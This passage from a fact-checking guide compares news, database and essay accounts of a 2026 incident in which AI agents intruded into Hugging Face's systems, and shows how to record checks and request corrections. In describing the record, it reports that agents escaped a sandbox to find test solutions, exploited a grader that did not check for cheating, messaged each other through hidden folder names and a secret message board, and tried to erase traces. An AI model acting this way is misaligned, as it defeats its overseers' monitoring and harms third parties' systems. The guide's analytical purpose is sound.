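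The verdict is to discard the specimen, because six claims are wrong, one is unsupported and only one is right. A reader following the earlier stopping rule would have stopped much sooner, because claims 1 and 2 both name the wrong party. Reaching that point takes about four minutes once the documents are open. The specimen was built to fail, so its score isn't an estimate of how often real accounts are wrong.

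### The same errors in published accounts

Some published accounts contain milder versions of these errors.

ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026) refers to "OpenAI's ExploitGym", but researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State created the benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped to run it on their models, which may explain the error. The summary also describes an intrusion "against Hugging Face's infrastructure over a 4.5-day campaign". That wording is defensible, but the next person to shorten it will probably write "4.5 days inside Hugging Face".

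The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) wrongly presents two overlapping periods as consecutive. It describes the agents "roaming the internet for over four days before the incident", then one of them spending about two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems before carrying out more than 17,600 hacking actions. In the record, the attack itself lasted four and a half days, and the two and a half days were the last part of it. The article also treats the two models as two agents. One model can power any number of agents, and huggingface.wtf's *The Hugging Face Incident* has data on 1,206 that were involved in some way.

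That site's large type says that 700 agents "hacked into the private computers of a 12-billion-dollar company", but the note beside it says that roughly 700 transcripts "showed evidence" of taking part in the attack, which could include agents that helped without getting in. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* also opens with the figure of 700 without this qualification. It is still worth reading for its new evidence, published on 25 September, including that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. Any check of the intrusion's extent made in August is therefore worth repeating.

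The clearest case of an AI-written account is the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an incident database entry whose summary ends with the label "[AI generated]". The entry is dated 20 July and closely follows Hugging Face's first notice. It doesn't name OpenAI, which disclosed its involvement a day later. A checker with only the notice would have passed every sentence, which would have been correct on 20 July.

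*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* became outdated in the same way. Its author looked for the findings of OpenAI and METR and had found none by 16 August, but both were published ten days later. The list of open questions is therefore no longer current, though the account of the corrections is still useful.

### AI in Hugging Face's own investigation

Part of the primary record also depends on AI. Hugging Face wrote in its first notice that a language model had helped pick out the signals that revealed the attack. The company then ran AI agents over the log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the attacker had touched. It estimated that this took hours instead of days.

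Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It later used the model to decipher most of the agent's encrypted payloads.

Hugging Face has said that it used AI to analyze the evidence, but it hasn't said that AI wrote the notice or the timeline. A mistake in the analysis could still reach the published timeline and the articles based on it.

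The reconstruction is more trustworthy because Hugging Face matched the actions from the agent's logs with records from its own platform, and OpenAI later published findings from inside its own systems. The two companies agree that agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The exact count of actions has less support because it includes only those that Hugging Face could recover, and Swarm traces reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work. The right wording is therefore "about 17,600 recovered actions", because "the agents took 17,613 actions" implies that the total is known.

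### Patel's essay and its factual claims

The most debated retelling is *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He spent three days reading the reports by OpenAI and METR and told the story as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations".

The essay shouldn't be called AI-written. Patel thanks Oak Hu, who "paired with me for most of the writing", and two other people for help with research, but he doesn't credit an AI tool. Two days later, in a video version, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), he called the essay "a post I wrote last week". This doesn't prove that he didn't use AI, but he doesn't say that he did, and the evidence doesn't show it.

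The best-known replies aren't about factual errors either. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints objections from the neuroscientist Anil Seth and from Christian Catalini, and both object to the way Patel writes about the agents. Neither points to a wrong date, number or party in the passages he reprints. Comparing the essay with the record turns up a few:

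| Patel's statement | The record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After the July crash, OpenAI "did not realize" that agents had made Artifactory, the package program, into a communication network | Responders had linked activity to an "improvised message board" on 27 June, but leaders of incident response weren't aware of it | Too broad |
| Agents knew how to talk to each other by 12 May | One agent left a note on 12 May, and others began finding such notes on 13 May | A day early |
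| METR looked only at the "second civilization", which he dates from 7 July | METR's investigation covers 26 June to 13 July | Too narrow |
| The second civilization lasted until 12 July | The last recovered action at Hugging Face was on 13 July | A day short, unless he means the message board |

Only the first error is serious. According to OpenAI's report, one internal team saw message-board activity around 26 May, and a month later responders found it again and advised that the test could continue. The information didn't reach the people who needed it. An executive who relied on the essay could conclude that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the messages, and improve monitoring instead of communication.

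Two other details are fine in the essay but could cause errors in a summary. Patel calls the unnamed research model "Persistent-Sol", a nickname he invented because OpenAI had described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, so a model summarizing the essay could easily confuse the two. Patel also writes that ExploitGym's authors estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, but he links to a Substack newsletter, not their paper. Anyone who wants to repeat the figure would need to find where the authors gave it.

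Most of Patel's dates and events match the record. OpenAI's report includes the crash on 4 July, the restart of the tests on 7 July and the messages hidden in folder names on 8 July.

### The dispute over humanlike wording

Seth objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and "died trying", and to the suggestion that the work "probably felt like" a week of failure to the agents. He argues that agents don't experience anything, and that writing as if they do draws attention away from OpenAI's weak containment, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus agrees, and Seth also raised the argument with Patel directly on X.

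Patel partly defends his wording by quoting the agents' own output, including "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and noting that "collective" was their term. Those quotations can be checked, but "They became giddy with excitement" is his interpretation of them. No log can show whether a model felt anything, so neither that phrase nor Seth's flat denial can be marked confirmed from this record.

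Seth's concern about missing the practical causes is more convincing, though the essay does cover some of them, including the impossible tasks and a grader that didn't check for cheating. Avoiding humanlike verbs altogether would also be difficult. OpenAI's engineers write that an agent "reasoned" and "realized", and Hugging Face describes the intrusion "from the agent's point of view".

For checking purposes, it helps to rewrite the sentence in plain words and see what is left:

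| Patel's wording | Plain version | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "secret AI civilizations" | Agents exchanged messages through a shared program, and nobody at OpenAI knew | Yes, and the second half is wrong |
| "became giddy with excitement" | Agents produced text with exclamation marks after finding the messages | Yes |
| "it probably felt like" a week of failure | Agents had a humanlike experience of time | No |

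In the first row, "secret" sounds like part of the metaphor but is a claim about who knew what, so a fact-checker can't skip the colourful passages.

The critics' accounts need checking too, even if the critics are right about Patel's style. Marcus quotes the investor Jared Kubin as saying that the agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys "in public code repositories", but OpenAI's report says that they were in a public Hugging Face dataset. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, write that Patel praises agents that "tried to escape their sandbox to overwhelm HuggingFace's servers". The agents did escape, but they were looking for test solutions, and "overwhelm" suggests an attack meant to knock the servers offline.

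### Recording a check and asking for a correction

A useful record lets someone else repeat the check without asking the person who did it. One row per claim is enough. For ThreatCluster's summary, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account and date read | ThreatCluster, *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, 5 December 2026 |
| Words checked | "OpenAI's ExploitGym" |
| Evidence | ExploitGym paper, 11 May 2026, list of authors and institutions |
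| Finding | Wrong party: OpenAI used the benchmark but didn't create it |
| Label | Confirmed |
| Checked by | Name or initials |

The checker should also save a copy of the account. If there is more than one version, the evidence entry needs a version date. "Hugging Face timeline", for example, could mean the text from before or after 30 July, and the two versions conflict on third parties.

If an account misstates its source, it's worth asking the publisher for a correction. If it was right when it came out, as the OECD's entry was, an update is the fairer request, since its editors didn't make a mistake. Objections to style belong in a separate message, because an editor who could fix a wrong date in a minute may set aside a letter that also argues about machine consciousness.

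The request should quote the exact words, explain what is wrong, give the evidence and offer a replacement. For example:

> Your summary of the Hugging Face intrusion refers to "OpenAI's ExploitGym". Researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions created ExploitGym, as the author list of their 11 May 2026 paper shows. OpenAI ran an evaluation based on it. Could you change the phrase to "an OpenAI evaluation based on the ExploitGym benchmark" and add a dated correction note?

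If there are several errors, the request to the publisher should start with the one most likely to cause harm. If a claim is marked unknown or assessed, the checker should ask for a softer change, such as adding "according to Modal", because the publisher may have evidence the checker hasn't seen.

Most publications have a corrections address or a named author. Hugging Face's two posts link to their source files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers can follow edits and propose their own. The security address in the company's first notice is for people who think the intrusion affected them, so a note about wording would be a nuisance there.

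The dated note is worth asking for even for a one-word fix, because other writers and models with a search tool may already have copied the old version. Anyone who forwarded the account should send the correction to the same people without waiting for the publisher to reply.
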